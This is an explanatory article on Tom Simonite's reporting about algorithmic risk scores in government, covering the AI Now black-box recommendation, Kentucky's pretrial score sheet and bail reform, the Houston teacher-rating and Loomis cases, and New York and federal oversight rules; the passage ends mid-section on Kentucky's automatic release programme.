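# Tom Simonite on algorithms in criminal justice and government decision-making

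## Simonite's two articles and how courts use risk scores

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist and editor who covered artificial intelligence for the American magazine WIRED. Two of his articles there, from 2017 and 2019, are about governments using software to inform decisions about people. In the first, he reported that the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, had called on public agencies to stop using "black box" algorithms, meaning systems that outsiders cannot audit, test or review. In the second, he examined why risk scores had not made courts fairer, drawing on the legal scholar Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky.

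The scores come from pretrial risk assessments, tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Similar software is used in sentencing, prison management and parole. The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that found dozens of criminal justice algorithms across the United States, with at least one in every state.

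### The author and the articles

Simonite worked at New Scientist and then ran MIT Technology Review's San Francisco bureau. He joined WIRED in June 2017 and wrote about AI as a senior writer until July 2022, when he took over editing business stories (Roush, *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*, 2022). The Washington Post hired him as its tech companies editor in June 2024 (Roush, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*, 2024). An undated speaker biography, 1619 Education's *Tom Simonite*, also lists him as editing technology coverage for the Post from San Francisco.

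This account of the two articles is based on pages that cite or excerpt them. In a short passage from the 2017 article, posted by the AI Now Institute, Simonite reports the institute's recommendation and gives the case for it in the words of Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who cofounded the institute. She argued that citizens should be able to learn how a system that makes decisions about them works and how it has been tested. She wanted due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property, to cover an algorithm's decisions as fully as an official's. She also thought an agency could often disclose how a system performs without publishing its code. The passage contains one unattributed forecast, that these systems will grow more complex as machine learning spreads.

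The second article, *Algorithms Should've Made Courts More Fair. What Went Wrong?*, appeared on 5 September 2019. Molyneaux (2024), in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a post for the Kentucky Law Journal, relies on it for several facts about Kentucky. The state has used some kind of risk assessment since 1976. In 2011 it passed HB 463, which required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Legislators wanted fewer people in jail and a better way for judges to choose whom to release. In 2017 the state began releasing low-risk defendants without a judge's involvement. For racial disparities after the law, Molyneaux cites Stevenson and an early paper by Albright instead of Simonite.

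### What a judge decides after an arrest

A judge who sets bail decides the terms on which a defendant can leave jail while the case is open. Albright summarises the legal aim as setting the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. The judge can release the defendant without upfront payment (non-financial release), require the defendant to post a sum first (money bail), or order detention.

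Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at a Kentucky jail, a pretrial services officer interviews the defendant, works out a risk score and telephones the judge, who decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls the state had put online. In them, the officers gave the judge a name, an age, the charges, the risk information and a description of the incident that quoted the police report.

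Money bail in effect sorts defendants by what they can pay. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) describes the case of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested White in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, and the judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. In most states he might have gone to a bail bond agent, a business that puts up the money for a fee, but Kentucky bans these businesses. Even a few days in jail can make a person lose a job, and McKay notes that detention also makes conviction more likely, because people in jail are more willing to plead guilty.

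The public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant skips court or commits a crime, because there is a missed hearing or a victim, and the judge's name is on the release order. When a judge jails someone who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble, no one sees the mistake, because the defendant had no chance to prove the judge wrong. The judge doesn't learn from the case either, so experience on the bench does little to correct a habit of unnecessary detention.

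Albright puts this into a small model in which a judge minds only the damage to his or her own reputation. The expected downside of non-financial release is the chance of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) multiplied by the blame that follows. The expected downside of money bail is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the weight the judge gives to jailing someone. Money bail carries no blame in the model, because if a defendant posts the money and then commits a crime, the judge looks right to have been strict. The judge requires money whenever that option has the smaller expected downside.

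To illustrate how far this can push a decision, suppose that half of all defendants cannot pay bail, and that the judge considers the blame for a bad release 20 times worse than jailing someone. If jailing someone counts as 1, money bail has an expected penalty for the judge of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while releasing a defendant with a 10 percent chance of misconduct has one of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The judge therefore requires money bail, and would do so for any defendant whose risk is above 2.5 percent. It is harsh to assume that judges care only about their reputation. A judge who also worries about the person in the cell will count detention as a greater harm, but will still be pulled towards strictness as long as blame weighs more.

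### Kentucky's score sheet

Kentucky used a single, unchanged version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. The state's pretrial agency had built it by using regression, a statistical method, to find which facts in its own records about past defendants were associated with missed court dates and new arrests. Officers used the assessment as a checklist, answering twelve questions and adding up the points.

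| Question | Points for "yes" | Points for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or a past failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanor? | 2 | 0 |
| Past failure to appear on a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 |
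| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Albright explains that to verify an address, the officer had to use the defendant's own cell phone to get confirmation from at least five people. Means of support included a job, retirement, full-time study, disability benefits and care of a child.

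A man arrested while an earlier case against him is pending gets 7 points. He gets 2 more points each if he has failed to appear in court before, if he has a prior misdemeanor conviction, and if the officer cannot verify a local address. If all three apply and every other answer goes in his favour, he has 13 points, the highest score that still counts as moderate risk. A prior felony conviction would add 1 point and make him high risk.

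The judge heard only the risk level, not the score. A defendant with a pending case and an otherwise clean record scores 7, and the officer would describe him to the judge as "moderate" risk, the same level as the man who scored 13. The man who scored 14 would be placed in a different level, though his record was almost the same as that of the man who scored 13. The levels also came without percentages, so a judge could tell that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one, but not by how much, or how likely either was to miss court.

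A pending case affects the score more than any other answer. It is enough on its own to make a defendant moderate risk, and without it the other eleven answers add up to at most 17, so few people could reach 14. The weights were different before 18 March 2011, when a pending case counted for 5 points, a past failure to appear for 4, and a misdemeanor conviction, a felony conviction and a missing address for 1 each. The older sheet also had a question about whether a reference would come to court with the defendant or sign a bond, and high risk began at 13. The man with the felony conviction scores 12 on that sheet if someone vouches for him, which makes him moderate risk, but the same record assessed a few weeks later made him high risk.

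The tool still had some predictive value. Austin, Ocker and Bhati (2010), in *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation*, tested the older version and found a strong association between its three levels and later failures to appear or new arrests. But that finding is about groups, and a tool can rank groups well even when a single point decides a particular person's label. The single score also combines two different risks. Someone who forgets court dates can get the same total as someone likely to commit another crime, which is why Molyneaux, following a report by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, suggests a separate score for each risk.

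Outsiders could see the sheet's questions and weights, so it was hardly a black box in AI Now's sense. Albright could work out from court records the scores that the judges had not heard. Other tools are harder to inspect. Albright describes COMPAS, a rival product, as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. Kentucky's results were disappointing even though its tool was simple enough to work through by hand, so the secrecy described in the 2017 article cannot be the whole explanation for the disappointment described in the 2019 article.

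### Predictions and recommendations

A risk level is a prediction about a defendant. Somebody must then decide how much risk is acceptable and attach a recommended action to that level. People tend to call both the risk level and the recommendation "the algorithm", and Albright argues that this has muddled much of the research, since a study of a new tool often measures their combined effect.

Kentucky officers were already working out risk levels before June 2011, and could mention them on calls with judges if they came up. HB 463 then made the risk level a compulsory part of the conversation and added a recommendation of non-financial release for low and moderate risk, but no recommendation for high risk. The points and the cut-offs between levels did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

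The score sheet did not determine where the legislature should set that cutoff. In some other uses of risk scores, limited supply sets it. Many American cities, for example, rank homeless people by need and fill the available housing from the top of the list. Bail has no such limit, and a judge can release nearly everyone or hardly anyone. In Albright's data, about 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet before the law, judges had granted non-financial release in only 32 percent. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have recommended non-financial release for scores below 4, but it chose scores below 14. A legislature that wanted more people to face money bail could have used the same twelve questions and set the cutoff at 2.

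Albright sets out four possible arrangements, in order of how much they rely on the algorithm:

- The judge decides with no algorithm.
- The judge receives a prediction only.
- The judge receives a prediction with a recommendation, and may override it.
- A binding rule turns the score into the outcome, and no judge decides.

Kentucky has tried most of these. Before HB 463, judges could get only a prediction, and those who never asked for the risk level were in practice deciding without an algorithm. From June 2011, judges had a prediction with a recommendation. The automatic release of low-risk defendants, which began in 2017, is a binding rule, at least for that group.

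Much of the optimism about risk scores came from research that compared judges' unaided decisions with those of a binding rule. Albright cites the best-known result, from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, that jail populations could fall by 42 percent with no rise in crime if an algorithm made the bail decisions. Under HB 463, judges still made those decisions. The law gave them a label and a default that they could set aside in two words, and they could still be blamed for a bad release, so the 42 percent figure was not a forecast of the law's effect.

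## The 2017 call for public agencies to stop using "black box" algorithms

Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) made ten recommendations in the *AI Now 2017 Report*, and Simonite's first article covered the one listed first. They wanted "core public agencies", such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, to stop using "black box" AI and algorithmic systems. This included any unreviewed or unvalidated use of pre-trained models, systems licensed from vendors, and algorithmic processes built in-house. At a minimum, they wanted such systems to be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to accountability standards.

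The last sentence of the recommendation sets a minimum, which makes the recommendation a condition rather than a ban. An agency that opens a system to outside testing no longer has a black box and can presumably keep using it. Campolo and colleagues did not specify in the recommendation who should do the auditing or how many errors would be too many. An agency could therefore meet the minimum with a tool that performs badly, as long as the public could find that out.

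The recommendation's wording covers more than systems too complex for anyone to explain, which is what many people mean by "black box". In a footnote, Campolo and colleagues define AI as everything from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks. A simple points checklist would count as a black box if an agency kept it secret, while a neural network that outsiders could test thoroughly might not, even if nobody could explain its individual outputs. Kentucky's score sheet was published, so it was not a black box in this sense. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* used the narrower meaning and described the recommendation as largely about deep learning, the technique behind face recognition. Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, extended the term further to cover opaque government processes as well as opaque technology.

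### The due process argument

The recommendation gives its legal reason in a phrase, "serious due process concerns". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Before the state takes away a person's liberty or job, it must have a reason and follow a fair procedure.
2. A fair procedure gives that person a real chance to show that the reason is mistaken.
3. If the reason is a score from a system closed to review, the person has no such chance.

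If all three hold, an agency that makes serious decisions with a closed system must either open it or stop using it.

The duty to follow a fair procedure is settled law, but it covers only certain interests. For example, a teacher with a continuing contract has a legal right to the job, but a federal court in Tennessee held that teachers there had no such right to a performance bonus. The duty to have a reason is also limited, because courts generally ask only whether a policy is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and an inaccurate tool can pass that test.

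The right to contest a decision is well established too. The federal appeals court that covers Texas has long required schools to give a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. How much detail is enough depends on the circumstances, because due process is flexible. Whether secrecy prevents a challenge depends partly on the facts of the particular system, and two courts that considered the question reached different conclusions.

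### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. The teachers' union sued, and the opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how the ratings worked. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and gave each teacher one of five ratings.

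Any figure below −2 put a teacher in the lowest rating. A teacher with a raw score of −3 would get a figure of −2.0 if the standard error was 1.5, which meant "below" average growth, but about −2.1 if it was 1.4, which meant "well below". The teacher could not calculate either the raw score or the standard error.

In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It removed between 20 and 25 percent of them in each of three school years. SAS would not reveal its formulas or source code to the teachers or even to the district, which admitted that it never checked the scores. An expert for the teachers, who saw far more of the code than any teacher could, was unable to reproduce the scores. To correct one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every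 teacher, which could have changed everyone else's score.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers fired over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith agreed with the teachers that they also needed a chance to test the evidence against them.

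Press accounts differ on what he decided. Nextgov got both the court and the ruling wrong when it reported that a "circuit court" had found a violation of the teachers' due process rights. Courthouse News reported both correctly. Smith was a magistrate judge in a federal district court, and his opinion of 4 May 2017 dealt only with the school district's request to end the case without a trial. He denied that request on the procedural due process claim and granted it on all the others. The school district settled that October, so no court made a final ruling on the claim. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported that the district would pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using the system. The AFT, the national teachers' union, described the second term more loosely, as an agreement to restrict the use of such scores. The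 change was partly a formality by then, because the district had told the court that it ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

The teachers had also argued that EVAAS was too biased and erratic to be a rational way of judging anyone. Smith rejected this claim, even assuming their criticisms were correct, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. Their claim about secrecy survived. That outcome supports AI Now's emphasis on review, but it also means that a school district could satisfy this part of the law with a poor system that teachers could check.

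### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

Ten months earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected a similar challenge to a secret score in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rates a defendant from one to ten on pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis was high risk on all three. The trial judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences together included six years of confinement.

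Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score's accuracy without it. The justices rejected his appeal 7–0 (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). They reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check the answers to 21 questions about his record, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading.

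That reasoning covers the inputs to the score but not the calculation. A Kentucky defendant who knows that a pending case counts for 7 points can add up the points on the sheet and catch a mistake. Loomis could confirm that the report had the right number of arrests, but not how an arrest affected his score or whether the software had worked as intended.

The justices did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as decisive on whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular individuals, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on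 Wisconsin's population.

It is unclear how much protection this gives, because a warning that a score may be unreliable does not help a judge work out how far to discount it. The justices also accepted the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which a defendant would struggle to disprove. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers on both sides could answer few questions about how it worked, and her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, leaving the ruling in place (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

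The weight given to the scores may explain the different outcomes. Houston had made low scores an official reason to end a teacher's contract, and Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore them. The Wisconsin justices concluded that the trial judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. Secrecy therefore seems to matter most legally when a score is the main reason for a decision. This gives agencies an incentive to describe their software as one factor among many, whether or not officials treat it that way.

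### How common the problem is

The cases prove that government bodies used secret scores in decisions about jobs and prison, and that the people affected could not fully check them, but they don't establish how often this happens. To sue, a person has to know that software played a part, and needs a lawyer and a legally protected interest. Houston's teachers had the support of a union with more than 6,100 members, while someone denied a welfare payment would usually have no such support. That suggests many problems never reach a court. On the other hand, lawyers choose strong cases, so Houston may be worse than a typical agency. A reliable estimate would require a list of the systems in use and a way to check a sample of them.

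### Trade secrets, testing and explanation

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their formulas private. Houston's lawyers argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted that SAS could keep them, but held that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy, which could cause the vendor to lose a customer.

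Crawford responded to this objection by saying that agencies could often publish a system's performance and keep its code private. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica had already shown that outsiders can usefully test a system without seeing its code. In 2016 they analysed scores from COMPAS, whose formula Northpointe kept secret, using data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly judged high risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly judged low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

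Both sides in a dispute like this can have correct figures. Campolo and colleagues cite work by the criminologist Richard Berk on the trade-offs that arise when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and its "high risk" label is right 60 percent of the time in each. In the first group it labels 50 people high risk, 20 of them wrongly, so 40 percent of those who would not reoffend get the wrong label. In the second it labels 20 people high risk, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10 percent of those who would not reoffend. Public testing would reveal all of these numbers, but people would still have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

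Performance figures are also little help to someone who suspects a mistake in a single score. A Houston teacher might learn from them that EVAAS was right on average, but not whether somebody had entered her students' results wrongly. To check that, she would need the calculation and, because each score depended on the others, the data for every teacher. In comments to a New York City task force, the AI Now Institute (2019) complained that vendors make broad proprietary claims, often with no evidence that legitimate inspection would harm them competitively. The complaint is fair, though inspection might still harm vendors in some cases.

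Agencies could also be required to explain each decision, but Campolo and colleagues left this out of their minimum requirements and cite scholars who doubt it would work. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a "right to explanation" is probably the wrong remedy. Others disagreed about whether European data protection law contained such a right, and about what would count as an explanation to different people. The Houston case shows why the doubts are reasonable. The district could have told a teacher that her students' results had grown too slowly, but she would have had no way to check that explanation.

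Campolo and colleagues acknowledge that testing also has a weakness. An auditor, like a judge, never learns which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released, so even a fully open system can be hard to evaluate.

### New York City's task force

New York was the first American city to set up a task force on the subject, according to InfoQ's *New York Creates Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Making* (2018). The city council passed the law in December 2017, two months after AI Now's recommendation, and the mayor appointed the members in May 2018. According to the final report (City of New York, 2019), their assignment included procedures for explaining decisions to the people affected, detecting disproportionate effects on protected groups, and publishing enough information for the public to assess each system.

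*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) said that after almost a year and many requests, the city had not identified "even a single system" to the task force on which they both served. Officials had cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these concerns could be real, but argued that nobody could weigh them without basic details of actual systems. The city had also made the task force abandon a standard form that would have asked developers and operators for such details.

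There was also a dispute about definitions. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a member from outside government who wanted a definition broad enough to include a spreadsheet, depending on how it was used. The official report notes that it is not always clear what counts as a "decision". A narrow definition would exclude simple but important tools, while a very broad one could require an agency to do too much paperwork about ordinary software.

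The report, released in November 2019, recommended a central office to guide agencies and set priorities. It states that members sometimes reached consensus by choosing general recommendations over specific ones. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, Meredith Whittaker, an AI Now cofounder who had served on the task force, said that the city had stonewalled and that the report could have been written without a task force. She had coauthored the 2017 recommendation, and Barocas had helped edit the report containing it, so these critics were not neutral. But Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported the same complaint from other members and observers, and the city did not answer Nextgov's question about the missing catalogue of systems.

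At the same time, the mayor created the post of algorithms officer. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the officer was not guaranteed a full list of the city's systems. Human Rights Watch (2019) added that the new oversight exempted police investigative tools.

### Federal rules in 2026

Federal agencies now have more specific duties. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum of 3 April 2025, gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They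 must also offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

One requirement, close to Crawford's proposal, is that an agency without access to a vendor's source code must still test the system, for example by sending it queries and examining the outputs. In other respects the rules fall short of what AI Now wanted. The independent reviewer works inside the agency, so the public does not do the auditing. The definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, which AI Now had included. The "principal basis" test could also exclude a score that an agency describes as one factor among many, as in the Loomis case. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and the memorandum creates no rights that the public could enforce. It applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have covered Houston's schools or Wisconsin's courts.

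After the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from active use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Waivers were rare, but the Department of Energy exempted two uses by reclassifying them as not high-impact.

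The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted updated inventories nor answered the reporters. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. Without an update, the public could not tell whether the department had tested the app as the rules required, or how someone the app misidentified could appeal.

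## What happened in Kentucky after judges had to consider risk scores

Kentucky largely avoided the secrecy at issue in Houston and Wisconsin because its score sheet was public. Its experience is evidence about whether judges change their decisions when a state gives them an open tool and tells them to consider it. Simonite drew on Megan Stevenson's 2018 article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which covers more than a million cases from before and after HB 463 took effect.

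### The promises behind HB 463

Kentucky's jails and prisons filled up during the 2000s, and by 2010 they were seriously straining the state budget. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal policy group, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that risk assessment was presented as a "smart on crime" response by supporters, who hoped the new requirement would let Kentucky jail fewer people with little effect on public safety.

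The legislature passed the bill in February 2011, and it took effect that June. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* explains that judges could add monitoring, drug tests or supervision when they released moderate-risk defendants under the new default, and kept their discretion over high-risk defendants.

Other states came to see Kentucky as a model. The Intercept (2020) reports that 67 current and former district and state attorneys called its programme "very effective" in 2016. In The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015), Tim Schnacke, who has written extensively about bail, called the state a leader but warned of huge problems as long as money stayed in the system. The article describes a defendant named Jones, who first went to jail about 14 months before a judge lowered his bail to $2,500. A relative paid, and prosecutors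 later dropped the charges, but by then Jones had lost his job and apartment.

### Stevenson's before-and-after comparison

Stevenson examined 1,030,732 cases from July 2009 to July 2016, or about 147,000 a year. She looked for sharp changes in June 2011, when HB 463 took effect, and in mid-2013, when Kentucky replaced its own tool with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Gradual influences such as the economy or drug use rarely alter bail decisions from one month to the next, so a sudden jump in June 2011 would probably be due to the law.

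| Outcome | Before HB 463 | After HB 463 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial release | 21% | 34% |
| Release within three days | 63% | 67% |
| Failure to appear | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| Rearrest before trial | 7.3% | 8% |

With so many cases, these changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to tell which part of the law caused them. HB 463 made the risk level compulsory and attached a recommendation to it on the same day, and both were part of a larger package of criminal justice reforms. Kentucky also began deferring the prosecution of some drug possession cases in 2011. The study therefore measures what happened when the whole package took effect, and cannot isolate the effect of showing a judge a risk level.

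It also covers only one state. Stevenson and Doleac describe a similar disappointment in Virginia, which in 2002 adopted a sentencing tool meant to steer the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders away from prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter alternative went from 34 to 33 percent. But they note that jail populations plummeted in New Jersey after a broad bail reform that included risk assessment. Kentucky's result shows that a state can require risk scores and gain little from them, but not that this will happen everywhere.

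### Why so few more people left jail

Non-financial release rose by 13 percentage points, but release within three days rose by only 4. According to Stevenson, this is because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid a small amount and gone home anyway.

For every 100 defendants, the law moved about 13 from money bail to non-financial release, but only about 4 more people left jail within three days. This suggests that 9 of the 13 would have been out by then under the old rules, which would explain why the change in bail looked so much bigger than the change in who was in jail. The estimate is based on net changes, so it doesn't account for any defendants for whom judges became stricter.

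The nine did benefit financially. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*, a person who posts cash bail gets it back when the case ends, if there have been no violations, but must also pay filing fees. A defendant on non-financial release keeps that money for the months the case takes. This could matter a great deal to someone living from one pay cheque to the next, but it doesn't reduce the number of people in jail.

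If judges had followed every recommendation, 90 percent of defendants would have received non-financial release, but Stevenson found that 29 percent did. That figure is lower than the 34 percent in the table, presumably because it includes later years, when much of the increase had faded. Albright's figure of 32 percent for the period before the law comes from a different selection of cases, so Stevenson's lower figure does not mean that non-financial release fell.

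Stevenson and Doleac calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, about nine times the actual increase. Their brief reports the actual increase, from 63 to 67 percent, for those two groups, while Stevenson's article reports it for all defendants. About nine in ten defendants were low or moderate risk, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

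Judges also differed widely in how often they followed the recommendation. Some granted non-financial release to more than 70 percent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, overriding the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Missed court dates and new arrests

The law's supporters had expected it to do little harm to public safety. In Stevenson's table, failures to appear rose by 2 percentage points, or roughly a quarter, although the increase is about 3 points in her text. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, or about a tenth.

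These increases count against the promise that the state could release more people with almost no rise in missed court dates or arrests, especially since releases rose so little. They do not show that the newly released defendants were dangerous. An arrest is not a conviction, and The Intercept points out that people miss court because they have the wrong date, are in hospital or cannot find child care.

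The rise in missed court dates is also surprisingly large compared with the rise in releases. If both percentages are shares of all defendants, 4 more people in every 100 left jail within three days and 2 more missed court. The extra releases could explain the whole increase only if half of the additional people released missed court. It seems more likely that some defendants who would have been released anyway were less careful about their court dates once they had no money at stake.

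### How the gains faded

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase in non-financial release had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The actual release rate had risen less, and Stevenson and Doleac report that it fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

Stevenson's interpretation is plausible, because the default had not changed and judges were free to depart from it. But it is less certain than her estimate of the initial jump, because a gradual decline over several years could also reflect changes in the charges or defendants before the courts.

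In 2013 Kentucky became the first state to pilot the PSA, a tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. It assigns points based on a defendant's age and past involvement with the criminal justice system, including failures to appear in court and violent convictions. On a combined scale from 2 to 12, a defendant under 23 who has missed court once in the past two years and has served time for a misdemeanor scores 8.

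According to The Intercept, replacing the old score sheet with a new tool had no effect on how many people Kentucky released or on racial disparities, so it is hard to blame the disappointing results on the score sheet. Better predictions can improve decisions only if judges act on them, and most judges were still setting aside most of the recommendations.

Demontez Campbell's case illustrates how easily people can misread the tool's part in a decision. Police in Hardin County arrested him for burglary in about 2018. He received a moderate risk rating, and the judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell could not pay, spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty. The Intercept describes the rating as the reason he had to pay cash bail. But under HB 463, the recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant was release without money bail, so Campbell went to jail because the judge departed from that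 recommendation.

### Race and the county of arrest

Before HB 463, white defendants were about 2 percentage points more likely than black defendants to receive non-financial release. Afterwards the gap was about 10 points. Those two numbers alone don't show that the tool, or the judges using it, had started to treat black defendants worse.

Stevenson attributes the overall pattern mainly to geography. Judges in rural counties, where most defendants were white, changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. White defendants therefore benefited more statewide, which could happen even if every judge treated black and white defendants alike.

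This invented example exaggerates how separate the white and black populations are. A rural county has 900 white defendants and 100 black defendants, and an urban county has the reverse. Judges in both counties initially grant non-financial release to 20 percent of each group. After a new law, the rural judges raise the rate to 40 percent for both groups, and the urban judges raise it to 30 percent.

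| Invented example | Non-financial release before | Non-financial release after |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county, 900 white defendants | 180 (20%) | 360 (40%) |
| Rural county, 100 black defendants | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Urban county, 100 white defendants | 20 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| Urban county, 900 black defendants | 180 (20%) | 270 (30%) |
| Both counties, 1,000 white defendants | 200 (20%) | 390 (39%) |
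| Both counties, 1,000 black defendants | 200 (20%) | 310 (31%) |

The statewide gap grows from nothing to 8 points, although neither county ever has a gap. To test whether something like this happened in Kentucky, Stevenson compared black and white defendants within the same counties. She found that white defendants were still more likely to be released after HB 463, but by about the same margin as before, so the law had apparently not changed the disparity.

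Her county comparison does not fully explain the gap's growth from 2 to 10 points, because the graph that adjusts for county plots release, while the 10-point gap is in the type of bail. Most of the people whom the law moved to non-financial release would have left jail anyway, so bail decisions within a county could have become more unequal without much effect on release. Albright's later research does examine bail type, and it found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk black defendants.

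Even if geography explains the statewide disparity, it still harmed Black defendants, who got less of the benefit of a state law because of where police arrested them. County practice still varied widely in 2018, when the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy found that the share of cases ending in non-financial release before trial ranged from 5 percent in McCracken County to 68 percent in Martin County. In Marshall County, which borders McCracken, it was 51 percent.

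Stevenson concluded that her findings should ease fears about race but not eliminate them. That is a fair reading, since the racial gap in release held steady within counties while the gap in bail type grew statewide. Molyneaux, in the post for the Kentucky Law Journal, goes much further, describing the disparities as "the result of risk assessment tools". Molyneaux lists Stevenson's article among studies showing that the tools harm groups of defendants, but does not mention her explanation about counties. Molyneaux also suggests that the algorithm may be correct and that judges introduce bias when they override it. If so, the remedy would have to address overrides, and redesigning the score sheet alone would achieve little.

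### Automatic release without a judge

Kentucky took another approach with low-level cases and removed the judge's decision. This programme began as a pilot in a few counties in September 2013, and most counties joined during 2016. Molyneaux, citing Simonite, dates it to 2017, which is when it became mandatory statewide.

In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied the programme in 99 of the state's 120 counties. A defendant qualified if the arrest was an ordinary new one, every charge was on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors such as shoplifting or driving without insurance, and the PSA score was below 8. About 21 percent of cases met all three conditions. These defendants were released on recognizance, meaning they signed a promise to return to court and owed no bail even if they broke it.

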